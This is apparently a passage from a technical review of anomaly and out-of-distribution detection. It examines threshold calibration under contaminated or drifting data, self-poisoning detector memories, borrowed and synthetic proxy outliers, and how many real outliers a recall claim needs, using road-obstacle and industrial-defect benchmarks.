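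### Treating the mixture as normal data

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that calibrating on the unlabelled data as if they were all normal usually gives too few alarms. Outliers in the data tend to have high scores, so they push the threshold up.

The loss of recall depends on the target false-alarm rate. If 50 of 1,000 inputs are outliers and have the 50 highest scores, a 10% target leaves 100 inputs above the threshold, 50 outliers and 50 normal ones. Recall is 100%, and the false-alarm rate is 50/950, or 5.3%. A 2% target leaves only 20 inputs above the threshold, all outliers, so the other 30 outliers go undetected. A threshold set on clean data at the same target would have detected all 50.

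False-alarm targets for cars are so low that even very rare outliers have this effect. If one frame in 10,000 shows an unknown object and the target is one false alarm in 36,000 frames, a threshold set on the mixture flags one frame in 36,000 altogether, so it can catch at most 28% of the frames with unknown objects, even if the scores rank the frames perfectly.

Deleting the highest scores before calibration can push the false alarm rate above its target. If the data contain no outliers and the engineer removes the top 5%, a threshold set to flag 10% of the remaining data will flag 14.5% of normal inputs. Bashari and colleagues avoid this by having a person label the highest-scoring inputs, perhaps 50 of them, and removing only confirmed outliers.

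*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove suspected outliers from training data without labels or knowing what share of the data are outliers. In tests with eight detectors and ten security-related datasets, this raised F1 by 11.2% on average. But a higher F1 doesn't show that a threshold meets its false-alarm target.

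### When the normal data change

So far the normal data have stayed the same, but in practice they drift. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the effect in 96 combinations of neural networks for images, text or documents with normal and outlier datasets. Thresholds set on the training data for 10% false alarms produced 19.4% false alarms on new normal data, compared with 10.0% for thresholds set on held-out data from the same source as the new data.

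The features had mainly become more spread out. Shifting their centre back did not lower the false-alarm rate, but correcting both centre and spread with labelled normal data removed about 75% of the excess false alarms. A correction estimated from the unlabelled stream removed only 38%.

Balachandran attributes the whole gap to drift, but some of the settings use standard datasets such as CIFAR-10, whose training and test images come from the same source. Part of the gap probably arose because calibration reused the detector's training data, as with PatchCore's false alarms. A new camera or season could cause a larger or smaller shift than these experiments did.

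### A contamination-adjusted quantile

Balachandran's remedy, called CDC, sets the threshold from recent unlabelled scores and allows for the outliers among them. It first estimates the contamination rate, which is the share of outliers in the recent scores. It converts each recent score to a conformal p-value by comparing it with the old normal scores. Without outliers or drift, half of these p-values should exceed 0.5. If only 47.5% do, the shortfall suggests a contamination rate of 1 − 0.475/0.5 = 5%. CDC then adds a margin for chance variation to get an upper estimate, p_up.

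The threshold is then a quantile of the recent scores, at the level

1 − a(1 − p_up) + e, where e = √(ln(2/η)/(2n)) + 1/n

Here a is the target false-alarm rate, n is the number of recent inputs and η is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample. With 4,000 inputs, η = 0.05 and the 5% estimate above, p_up is 9.3% and e is 2.2%. For a 10% target, the level is 93.1%, so about 276 of the 4,000 inputs lie above the threshold.

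The guarantee rests on the fact that the normal inputs above a threshold cannot outnumber all the inputs above it:

false-alarm rate ≤ (share of all inputs above the threshold)/(1 − p) ≤ a(1 − p_up)/(1 − p) ≤ a

The last step requires only that p_up is at least the true rate p. The outliers can have any scores. In the example, if 5% of the inputs are outliers, 3,800 are normal. Even if all 276 inputs above the threshold were normal, the false-alarm rate would be 7.3%.

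Drift often makes p_up safer. If normal inputs score higher than before, fewer p-values exceed 0.5, and the estimated contamination rate rises. Outliers that score like typical normal inputs can make the estimate too low. The guarantee holds only if the first effect is at least as large as the second, which nobody can check without labels. A user can instead set p_up by policy, say at 10%, and the false-alarm limit then holds for any true contamination rate up to 10%.

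Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs in which the old threshold gave at least 12% false alarms and outliers made up no more than 10% of the stream. CDC's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. Its median recall was 67% of the recall achieved by an oracle threshold, which was set on known normal data from the current source. At that ratio, CDC would catch about 40% of the outliers if the oracle caught 60%. The median fell from 81% of oracle recall when outliers made up 1% of the stream to 54% when they made up 10%.

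Some of that loss comes from cautious calibration, since the actual false-alarm rate was less than half the permitted 10%. Removing the margin on the contamination estimate raised median recall, but only to 71% of the oracle's.

The margin e is a bigger obstacle for cars because it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. For a target of one false alarm in 36,000 frames, CDC would flag nothing until e fell below 1/36,000, which takes over two billion independent frames. A margin designed for extreme quantiles, such as Deng's tolerance limit, would need far fewer frames.

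### Outlier memories full of normal data

Some detectors also use the unlabelled stream to change the scores. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores the features of the most suspicious inputs so far. It scores a new input by how little it resembles the stored normal images and how much it resembles the stored suspicious ones, so storing one sleigh should make the next easier to spot.

Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector missed 25% of outliers that looked very different from the normal classes, while the most closely related earlier method missed 58%. The detector did no better than the earlier method on outliers similar to the normal classes, missing 57% against 55%. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (2025) describes a later detector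 with two such memories, one for normal inputs and one for outliers.

The weakness is that the detector fills its memory based on its own unverified predictions. If it stores the highest-scoring 10% of every batch, it stores frames even from batches with no outliers. If only one of 10,000 frames contains an unknown object, the resulting memory of 1,000 frames holds at least 999 normal ones. New frames that resemble these then get higher anomaly scores, so more normal frames enter the memory.

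Balachandran describes the process with a simple formula. If a share r of the "outlier" memory is really normal data, the next entry is normal with probability c + br. The term c is the rate of wrong entries when the memory is clean, and b is the strength of the feedback. For b below 1, r settles at c/(1 − b), or at 1 if that is smaller. The first three columns below are measurements and the last follows from the formula:

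| Outliers in the stream | c | b | Normal data in the "outlier" memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When only 1% of the data are outliers, feedback contributes almost nothing because the memory fills with normal data. This may explain why such detectors do well in tests with many outliers but badly in streams with few.

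When outliers arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, over 90% of the memory was normal data. AUROC was 0.163 lower on average than for the same detector without updates, and 0.114 lower in a repeat with new random seeds. The detector also almost stopped raising alarms, which an operator could wrongly take to mean that the road had no unknown objects.

The version Balachandran tested stores a fixed share of each batch and discards the oldest entries. Yang and colleagues instead discard the entries that look least like outliers, and they start with artificial outliers cropped from training images, so their detector may be more robust. But when its memory has room for more entries than there have been outliers, some of the entries must be something other than outliers.

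A memory of normal inputs can go wrong in the opposite way. If the network confidently labels a sleigh as a bicycle and stores it as normal, the next sleigh looks familiar. Balachandran found this problem to be milder, with an average AUROC loss of 0.026. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) acknowledges the same risk for a memory that admits inputs by confidence. Its method checks for stored inputs that change class and, if necessary, restores the original model and memory.

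Balachandran's safeguard decides whether to add an input to the memory by comparing it with a fixed set of normal inputs rather than with the memory itself. With this safeguard, at most 11% of entries were wrong. However, on these data, the resulting memory brought no median gain in recall over using no memory.

### Two explanations for the same scores

CDC loses recall partly because its margins are cautious, but Balachandran also proves that, in the worst case, every method without labels loses some recall. For example, the target might be 10%, and exactly 10% of normal inputs used to exceed the old threshold. Among 1,000 new inputs, 145 exceed it.

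One explanation is harmless drift, in which all 1,000 inputs are normal but a change such as wet roads has pushed more of their scores above the old threshold. Another is that the normal data have not changed but 50 of the inputs are outliers. In that case, 95 of the 950 normal inputs exceed the threshold, as expected, and so do all 50 outliers, whose scores are distributed over the upper tail like those of the 95 normal inputs.

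The scores have the same distribution under both explanations, so a rule based only on scores will set the same threshold in either case, however much data is available. To keep false alarms at 10% if the cause is drift, the rule can flag only 100 of the 145 high-scoring inputs. If the 50 are outliers, the higher threshold misses the same proportion of them as of all 145, so recall is 100/145, or 69%. The old threshold would have caught all 50 with 10% false alarms.

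In general, a share p of the inputs are outliers above the old threshold, and a further a(1 − p) are normal inputs above it. The rule may flag only a share a in total, so

recall ≤ a / (p + a(1 − p))

With a = 0.10 and p = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.10/0.145 = 0.69. It rises to 0.92 if outliers make up 1% of the inputs and falls to 0.53 if they make up 10%. For the car, with one false alarm allowed in 36,000 frames and an unknown object in one frame in 10,000, the ceiling is 0.22.

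The 69% ceiling limits the recall a method can guarantee, but higher recall is possible if real outliers score well above the normal tail. CDC's median recall of 67% comes from ordinary outliers at several contamination rates, so its closeness to the ceiling doesn't show that CDC is nearly optimal.

Outliers that resemble normal data can be very hard to detect. Balachandran moved each outlier's features halfway towards those of its nearest normal neighbour and tested a detector that used the safeguarded memory. Recall dropped from 62% to 4%, but the false-alarm rate stayed near 5%, so monitoring false alarms alone would not have revealed the problem.

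Exceeding the ceiling requires information that rules out one of the explanations. If the normal data cannot have drifted, the old threshold still works. If outliers always score above the range that drift can reach, a threshold in the gap separates them from normal data. A limit on the contamination rate protects the false-alarm rate, as in CDC, but both explanations in the example remain possible under a limit of 5%.

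A person can quickly tell drift from outliers by labelling a few inputs. In the example, if drift caused the high scores, a person who looked at 20 of the 145 high-scoring inputs would find only normal ones. If 50 of the 145 were outliers, the chance of finding none among 20 would be about 1 in 10,000.

### Drift on the road

In road images, drift can worsen the ranking of anomaly scores as well as make the threshold wrong. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) added smog, colour shifts and blur to street scenes with pasted objects. The false-alarm rate at 95% recall (FPR95) of PEBAL, then one of the best detectors, was 1.52% on the original images and 97.17% on the altered ones. Recalibrating the threshold could not have lowered the second figure, because FPR95 is measured at the threshold that gives 95% recall on the altered images, chosen with labels.

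ATTA therefore adapts the network in two stages. The first compares the image's overall feature statistics with those of the training images. The more they differ, the more weight the network's normalisation layers give to the new image's statistics. The second fits two bell curves to the pixel scores, treats pixels that clearly belong to the higher-scoring curve as outliers, and retrains the final part of the network on these guesses. The network returns to its original state before the next image, so errors cannot accumulate as they do in a memory.

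FPR95 on the altered images fell to 2.94%, though Gao and colleagues had chosen the method's settings using these images. On 60 real photographs of road hazards from the internet, it fell from 44.58% to 33.59%. Most of this gain came from the first stage, which corrects for the changed appearance and reached 37.48% alone. The second stage, which guesses which pixels are outliers, reached 43.66% alone. It also carries a risk in ordinary driving, because its two bell curves will divide the pixels into two groups even when the road is empty.

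The Indian road dataset by Laskar and colleagues separates the effect of unfamiliar surroundings from that of unknown objects. It allows a detector trained on Indian roads and one trained on Cityscapes, whose images come from Europe, to face exactly the same test images. A second test set comes from a cheaper dashcam. The results below are for RbA, a detector that flags regions resembling none of the known classes and that had borrowed outliers in its training:

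| Training images | Test camera | FPR95 | Recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Similar to training | 3.9% | 95.9% |
| Cityscapes | Same images as above | 80.7% | 78.9% |
| India | Dashcam | 29.4% | 76.6% |
| Cityscapes | Dashcam | 91.6% | 54.4% |

The first two rows differ only in their training data. Unfamiliar surroundings raise FPR95 from 3.9% to 80.7%, although the detector still finds 79% of the outlier pixels at a 5% false-alarm rate. Most of the increase comes from the hardest outlier pixels, which now score no higher than ordinary buildings or vehicles. The dashcam images also show different scenes and objects, so the camera may not account for the whole change in the last two rows.

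Lighting and weather can also affect detection. For the detector trained on Indian roads, FPR95 was 3.4% on clear daytime images and 74.4% on images taken at night, at dawn, or in rain or fog, even though the training set included some poor conditions. But SuperADD lost only three points of F1 in MVTec AD 2's lighting tests.

Some detectors are less sensitive to where their training images come from. When Laskar and colleagues measured errors only on the road surface, switching from Indian training images to Cityscapes raised RbA's FPR95 from 1.7% to 68.9%, but PixOOD's only from 4.3% to 5.1%, perhaps because PixOOD's pretrained encoder represents the road surfaces in both datasets similarly. Over the whole image, PixOOD's FPR95 rose from 39.4% to 73.7%. A car that looks for obstacles only on the road might therefore gain more from using a detector like PixOOD than from recalibrating a less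 stable one.

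## Substituting borrowed and synthetic outliers

Unlabelled data contain real outliers, but nobody knows which inputs they are. Proxy outliers avoid this problem because somebody borrowed, pasted or generated them, so their labels are certain. However, they are not the objects that the system will meet.

Engineers can use proxies to train a detector to give unfamiliar objects high scores, or use them in place of real outliers when setting a threshold, estimating recall or choosing between detectors. In training, a proxy only has to push the scores in a useful direction, and researchers can check the result on real outliers afterwards. But a threshold that catches 95% of the proxies catches 95% of real outliers only if the detector scores both kinds similarly. Most of the published evidence is about training.

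### Outlier exposure

Training on borrowed outliers is called outlier exposure, a strategy that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019. The usual loss, as Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write it in *AOE*, has two terms:

loss = cross-entropy on normal inputs + α × KL(equal shares ‖ predicted shares on proxies)

The cross-entropy term trains the network to predict the correct class. The KL divergence measures how far the network's class probabilities for a proxy outlier are from equal, and α sets the weight of that term.

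Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2021), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, applied the idea to the pixels of street scenes. Their approach is the "maximized entropy" of the 2021 benchmark table. With q classes, the loss for a proxy pixel is

ℓ_out = −(1/q) × Σ_c log p(class c)

If the network gives a sleigh pixel a share of 0.99 for bicycle and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other 18 classes, the loss is 7.1. The loss reaches its minimum, log 19 ≈ 2.9, when every class has a share of 1/19. The detector's anomaly score is the entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread, so the score is highest when the loss is lowest.

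The proxies came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Chan and colleagues removed images containing people, cars and other Cityscapes classes, which left 46,751. In each of four training rounds, they mixed 297 randomly chosen images from this set with 2,975 street scenes. Earlier researchers had used the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes itself as proxies. Chan and colleagues found those objects too uniform, and networks trained on them did poorly on other obstacle datasets.

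Training a network to assign equal probability to every class for an outlier ignores the outlier's resemblance to some classes. A school bus, for example, looks more like a truck than a cat. Wan and colleagues instead use a softened version of the network's own prediction as the training target. Across three image-classification benchmarks, this lowered FPR95 by 0.6 to 9.1 percentage points compared with ordinary outlier exposure.

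The threshold in this set-up does not depend on the proxies. It typically comes from normal data and lets 95% of that data pass. This separation is sound because badly chosen training proxies then reduce only recall, and the false-alarm guarantees still hold.

### Pasted, restyled and generated objects

A whole COCO photograph contains nothing but outlier pixels, so the network never sees a strange object beside a familiar road. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, therefore cut objects out of COCO and pasted them into Cityscapes images. Their detector is PEBAL, the one that later failed in smog and blur. Part of its loss acts on the energy score E:

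normal pixel: max(0, E + 12)²

pasted pixel: max(0, −6 − E)²

The loss pushes the scores of normal pixels below −12 and those of pasted ones above −6. Because training opened this gap using pasted objects, a real sleigh could still score −11, and a threshold of −9, in the middle of the gap, would miss it.

Pasted objects also keep the colours and camera characteristics of their original photographs, so a network can learn to spot this difference in style instead of learning what does not belong on a road. In *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023) used a generative network to redraw COCO objects in the style of Cityscapes before pasting them. On a benchmark of real obstacles from LostAndFound, average precision with the energy score rose from 52.3% to 69.9%, and FPR95 fell from 11.9% to 8.4%. Four other anomaly scores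 improved by similar amounts. Since the test objects were real, the gain is good evidence that the network had been relying partly on style. On 60 internet photographs of road hazards, average precision stayed below 50%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar surroundings.

Later work creates the objects with image generators instead of cutting them out. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses ChatGPT to list things that are unusual in a street, and the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint them onto empty road or over familiar objects. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ClimaOoD*, point out that objects painted this way often have an implausible size or position. Their generator scales each object to its distance, keeps it on the drivable surface and varies the weather. It produced 10,230 training images with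 93 kinds of object. Training RbA, the region-based detector from the Indian road tests, with these images raised its average precision on real road hazards from 78.3% to 81.3%. On the LostAndFound-based benchmark, its FPR95 fell from 3.97% to 3.52%.

In factories, the oldest proxies are patches of unrelated texture pasted onto pictures of good parts. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *DPA*, find these patches unnatural and find that text prompts cannot fully specify what a manufacturing defect looks like. They instead use examples of defects that factories have kept from older products. A diffusion model learns what, say, a bent lead looks like on one circuit board and adds it to another, after a vision-language model has ruled out impossible combinations such as a bent lead on a bottle. This makes the proxies more realistic, but only for products that fail in the same ways as older ones.

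### The dispute over assumed anomalies

Vojíř and colleagues reject proxies on principle. They argue that training on COCO objects or synthetic textures assumes what form an anomaly may take, which contradicts the meaning of "anomaly". A network trained on furniture and food might learn to find compact things with clear outlines and overlook a pile of sand.

The reply is that proxies improve the detection of real objects, and that using a varied collection requires fewer assumptions than using a narrow one. The poor results with leftover Cityscapes objects support the second claim. Vojíř and colleagues themselves provide the most useful figures on detection, because they list several detectors with and without borrowed outliers on the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* benchmark. UNO, the strongest overall, adds an explicit class for outliers.

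| Detector | Outliers in training | Anomaly task: AP | Anomaly task: FPR95 | Obstacle task: AP | Obstacle task: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | borrowed | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.16% |
| UNO | synthetic | 96.1% | 2.3% | 89.0% | 0.61% |
| RbA | borrowed | 94.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% | 0.08% |
| RbA | none | 86.1% | 15.9% | 87.9% | 3.33% |
| PixOOD | none | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.9% | 0.30% |

The two RbA rows make the cleanest comparison. Because obstacles cover so little of the obstacle images, the fall in FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08% raises precision at 95% recall from about 8% to about 78%. The original comparison lists UNO's second row as a version without outlier data, but Vojíř and colleagues note that it trains on synthetic anomalies. PixOOD's figures come from whichever of its versions did better on each task. The comparison does not include SAFe, which has since set a new best result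 on the obstacle task.

These gains only roughly reflect performance on kinds of object that are new to the detector. Chan and colleagues used separate datasets for training and testing but acknowledge some look-alikes, such as cats among the proxies and dogs in the test images. Tian and colleagues kept the types of object in training apart from those in the test sets, but they picked the best training round using public validation images, some of which show real obstacles, so real outlier labels still influenced the detector.

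The Indian road dataset is a harder test because its anomalies include water tanks and piles of sand, which are unlike most COCO objects. For RbA trained on Indian roads, borrowed outliers cut FPR95 on the road surface from 77.5% to 1.7%. When RbA learned its normal classes from Cityscapes, borrowed outliers cut the rate only from 99.1% to 68.9%, while PixOOD reached 5.1% without any. On the dashcam images, borrowed outliers lowered average precision for two of the three detectors that Vojíř and colleagues report with and without them, in one case from 70.0% to 62.1%. These figures pool all anomalies, so the benefit may be quite different for sand than for animals.

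PixOOD's industrial results are also mixed evidence for using synthetic outliers. Combining PixOOD with DRAEM, a detector trained on pasted textures, raised PixOOD's AUROC on MVTec AD from 97.0% to 98.6%. But the two best detectors in the same comparison, at 99.6% and 99.1%, use no synthetic defects.

On this evidence, the objection to training with proxies is overstated. Proxies usually help on familiar roads, and a test on real objects will show when they don't. The objection is much stronger against using proxies to set thresholds, because the assumed form of the anomaly then determines the threshold the engineer relies on.

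### Why catching 95% of proxies is not enough

Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the scores of real outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An engineer who has only proxies sets the threshold to catch 95% of them. If the proxies' scores are centred on 4, with the same spread, the threshold is 4 − 1.645 = 2.355. It catches 36% of real outliers. The detector is identical in every row below, and so is its recall on proxies:

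| Centre of proxy scores | Threshold | Recall on proxies | Recall on real outliers | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (much easier than real outliers) | 2.355 | 95% | 36% | 0.9% |
| 3 (easier) | 1.355 | 95% | 74% | 8.8% |
| 2 (equally hard) | 0.355 | 95% | 95% | 36% |
| 1 (harder) | −0.645 | 95% | 99.6% | 74% |

The top row is also the most attractive to an engineer without real outliers, since it appears to combine 95% recall with under 1% false alarms. The engineer could confirm the false-alarm rate on normal data.

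Proxies are likely to be too easy to detect. A pasted object has an artificial edge where two photographs meet, and its texture and image noise don't match its surroundings. It may also be too large. Outliers cover 2.37% of the pixels in the test images that Liu and colleagues generated, about twenty times the share in the benchmark's obstacle images. If the detector was also trained on the same proxies, it will score them even higher, for the same reason that PatchCore gives its own training images low scores.

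Varied proxies help less in calibration than in training. Suppose half the proxies are as hard as real outliers and half have scores centred on 4. A threshold that catches 95% of this mixture catches about 90% of real outliers. If only one proxy in ten is that hard, a threshold set the same way catches about 60%. Recall therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of how many easy objects to include, and the right mixture can't be worked out from normal data, however much there is.

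Researchers can test for artificial edges and noise by editing an image without adding an outlier. In *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity*, Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026) did this with pictures of a hydropower turbine. The AUROC between edited and unedited pictures of undamaged parts was 0.583, close to the 0.5 expected if the detectors could not tell them apart. Editing alone therefore explains little of the synthetic damage's high scores, but the test does not show that real damage would score as high.

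### Thresholds set on synthetic and real defects

Das, Gangireddy and colleagues (2026), in *FLASH*, compare the two kinds of threshold directly. They fitted five detectors to normal images from MVTec AD 2 and then changed only the data used to set the threshold. One threshold came from the real test defects, which makes it an oracle. The others came from held-out normal images and one of three types of synthetic defect:

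- borrowed textures in random blotches, as in DRAEM;
- defects from AnoStyler, which alters part of the image to match a text description;
- defects from their own method, FLASH, which has an image generator create a few defects per product, cuts them out and blends them into many other normal images.

Thresholds from FLASH gave SuperADD, the best of the five detectors, an average image F1 of 78.1%, compared with 83.6% for the oracle. Das and colleagues describe this as nearly closing the gap.

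The scores for single products are evidence against this. With thresholds from FLASH, all five detectors have the same image F1 on rice (81.08%), and the same is true of fabric, vials and sheet metal. Detectors this different would hardly agree to two decimal places unless they flagged every image. On vials the shared value is 85.71%, which is the F1 from flagging everything when three quarters of the images are faulty. SuperADD reaches 99.5% on vials with the oracle threshold, so its scores separate the images almost perfectly and its lower F1 comes from the proxy threshold. AnoStyler's thresholds were too high on rice, where one detector's F1 was 6.3%, which means that it missed nearly all the faulty images.

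Pixel F1 is more informative, because defects are so small that flagging everything scores close to zero. These are the results for SuperADD:

| Product | Real defects (oracle) | Borrowed textures | AnoStyler | FLASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 78.4% | 18.6% | 44.3% | 69.1% |
| Walnuts | 71.9% | 29.8% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| Rice | 58.8% | 6.2% | 25.4% | 51.9% |
| Vials | 57.1% | 56.5% | 46.6% | 39.4% |
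| Fruit jelly | 56.1% | 40.0% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| Wall plugs | 54.3% | 2.0% | 50.8% | 17.4% |
| Sheet metal | 35.9% | 2.5% | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| Cans | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 51.5% | 19.4% | 37.0% | 38.4% |

FLASH has the best average of the three, but it scores 13 points below the oracle. Across the other four detectors, it reached between 51% and 78% of the oracle's F1. The best source of proxies also varies by product. Borrowed textures nearly match the oracle on vials but fail on wall plugs, where AnoStyler does well. A factory without examples of real defects could not tell which source to trust.

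FLASH also used some knowledge of defects. A configuration file lists plausible faults for each product. Das and colleagues compared 17 random patterns for placing the synthetic defects, and chose one partly by how well the resulting thresholds worked on real defects. They chose the numerical settings using rice, walnuts, wall plugs and fruit jelly, then left them unchanged for the other four products. Among those four, FLASH achieved 88% of the oracle's F1 on fabric, 69% on vials and 21% on sheet metal.

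Their comparison omits the obvious alternative, a threshold set from normal images alone. On the public images of the same dataset, the label-free rule of Li and colleagues came within about one point of the best possible pixel F1, though with a different detector. Synthetic defects would have to beat such rules to justify the extra work. None of the road studies above compares a threshold set on proxies with one set on real obstacles.

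### Choosing a detector with synthetic defects

Proxies may be more useful for choosing between detectors, because scores on proxies and real outliers can differ as long as the best detector on proxies is also good on real outliers. Fung, Qiu and colleagues tested this with ten pretrained networks in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023). For each task, they picked the network with the highest AUROC on proxies and checked whether it was also the best on real outliers.

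Most networks had an AUROC close to 1.0 when tested on borrowed photographs of unrelated things, so these photographs were of little use for ranking the networks. Images made by blending two normal ones with a diffusion model worked better on natural subjects. Choosing a network with these images gave the best one for 109 of 200 bird species and 62 of 102 kinds of flower. In both cases, the actual outliers were other species.

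On industrial defects, the blended images identified the best network for 2 of 15 products in MVTec AD and none of 12 in a second dataset, VisA. Picking at random would be right about once in ten. Taking the largest network did better on MVTec AD, with 4 of 15 correct and an average AUROC of 0.733 against 0.706. Fung and colleagues explain that real defects are small local changes whose features lie close to those of normal images, whereas the blended images differ more broadly. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns similarly that, for sounds recorded inside electric cars, injected faults are a weak guide if the real ones differ from them.

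Pröll and colleagues had more success on MVTec AD by controlling how severe the synthetic defects were. An image-editing model added each type of defect at four levels, from barely visible to severe. The candidates were versions of PatchCore with different pretrained networks and settings, each built from one to eight normal images. The measure was choice regret, the AUROC on real defects of the best version minus that of the chosen one:

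| Basis for the choice | Average regret | Regret on the worst product |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version for all products | 0.029 | 0.105 |
| Mildest defects only | 0.016 | 0.043 |
| Most severe defects only | 0.025 | 0.095 |
| All four levels | 0.017 | 0.050 |

The single best version is a demanding baseline because finding it required the real test labels. Severe defects help less because nearly every version detects them. The generator also mattered in a smaller comparison, where DRAEM's pasted textures reduced regret only from 0.038 to 0.027, while two kinds of generated defect reduced it to about 0.01. However, the chosen versions were slightly worse than the single best version at outlining defects, perhaps because the synthetic defects were larger and more continuous than real ones.

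A low regret does not show where to put the threshold or how many defects the chosen detector will miss. Pröll and colleagues faced this limit with the hydropower turbine, for which they had 190 pictures of undamaged parts and none of damaged ones. AUROC on the synthetic damage was 0.980 overall, but 0.867 for the mildest pitting caused by collapsing vapour bubbles. They recommend using the system only under supervision at first, because its performance on real damage cannot be measured until there are photographs of such damage.

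## What a small number of real outlier labels can add

Teams can use a few dozen real outliers to test a detector's recall directly, which they cannot do with proxies, though a sample this small cannot represent every unknown object. Teams also use these outliers to set thresholds and train detectors, but both uses are riskier than testing.

### How many outliers a recall claim needs

Suppose a team fixes its threshold, then collects n independent outliers, and the detector catches them all. If the true recall is R, the chance of this is R^n. The lowest recall the team can claim with confidence 1 − δ is the value at which that chance falls to δ:

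R_min = δ^(1/n)

To show a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence, a detector must catch all of 59 outliers. Showing 99% recall takes 299 outliers without a miss. If the detector misses one outlier, showing 95% recall takes 93 outliers, and if it misses two, it takes 124. Deng's minimum numbers of normal images for false-alarm rates of 5% and 1% are also 59 and 299, because the calculation is the same for normal inputs.

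Even a detector with a true recall of 99% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 outliers and passing the test. The team should therefore decide beforehand how many outliers to collect and how many misses to allow. If it keeps adding outliers after a miss until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

The outliers must also be independent. RoadObstacle21's 327 images show only 31 kinds of object in eight scenes. If a detector tends to catch or miss all objects of one kind, each kind counts as one observation, and a perfect result supports a claim of only about 91% recall. If success depends mainly on the scene's light and road surface, each scene counts as one observation, and the supported recall falls to about 69%.

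The claim applies only to the population the outliers came from. If the team draws them at random from everything its cars encounter, the claim covers overall recall but not recall for each kind of object. If one object in fifty is a sleigh, a sample of 59 has a 30% chance of containing none, and a detector that misses every sleigh could still have 98% overall recall. If researchers pick the objects themselves, the claim doesn't extend to kinds they would never have picked. If those kinds make up 40% of the objects on real roads, 95% recall on the other 60% guarantees only 57% overall recall.

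A team can instead use its 59 outliers to choose the threshold. Placing it just below the lowest outlier score gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%. A threshold that misses two of the 59 appears to have a recall of 97%, but gives only 57% confidence that recall is at least 95%.

The cautious choice causes more false alarms. In the earlier example of two bell curves with centres two standard deviations apart, the exact threshold for 95% recall gives false alarms on 36% of normal inputs. Using the lowest of 59 outlier scores as the threshold typically raises that to about 62%.

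### Thresholds tuned on some of the defects

Cools and colleagues varied the share of MVTec AD defects available for tuning from 10% to 100%, with ten runs for each share, and counted misses over the full test set. The earlier leather result, 30 misses among 92 defects, comes from the 10% setting, which provided about 9 defects for tuning. The threshold did worse on screws, missing 58 of 119 defects when tuned on about 12 of them, and still missing 21 when tuned on 30%.

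The paper describes the chosen threshold as the one that maximises AUROC. Taken literally, this is impossible, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Cools and colleagues give no formula. They may have calculated AUROC from the yes-or-no decisions instead of the scores, which gives

(recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

This quantity does depend on the threshold. Maximising it means choosing the threshold where recall exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most, a common method when labels are available.

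The tuning rule, or the choice of which runs to report, must account for many of the misses, because a shortage of labels doesn't fully explain them. A threshold set just below the lowest score among n randomly chosen defects misses, on average, one in n + 1 of the remaining defects. That comes to about 8 misses each for leather and screws. With this threshold, the chance of 58 misses in a single run for screws would be about 1 in 5,000.

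When the labelled sample lacks a whole kind of defect, even its lowest score can be far too high a threshold. For bottles, a threshold tuned on every kind of defect made no errors, but leaving out contamination led to five misses. For tiles, tuning with two kinds of surface damage included gave perfect detection, but leaving them out led to 28 misses.

Perfect detection implies that all these defects scored higher than every good test image. A threshold just above the highest-scoring good image would have caught them, but tuning on the other defects had raised the threshold above that level. It is therefore safer to use a few labelled outliers to lower a threshold set from normal data than to raise it.

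### Training on a few faulty examples

Labelled outliers can also improve the scores, if there are enough of them. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* compares 14 detectors on simulated healthy and faulty cases. The table shows three of these detectors on the harder problem, with ten measurements per case. Each range covers the middle 95% of the simulations. The nearest-neighbour method trains only on healthy cases, while the support vector machine learns a boundary between healthy and faulty ones. XGBOD feeds the scores of several label-free detectors into a classifier trained on labels.

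| Detector | AUROC, 5 faulty examples | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 95.4–97.5% | 96.5–97.5% | 96.8–97.4% | 96.9–97.4% |
| XGBOD | 87.0–96.3% | 88.5–97.1% | 94.7–97.7% | 96.7–98.1% |
| Support vector machine | 35.5–92.2% | 51.4–95.1% | 91.7–96.7% | 94.8–97.5% |

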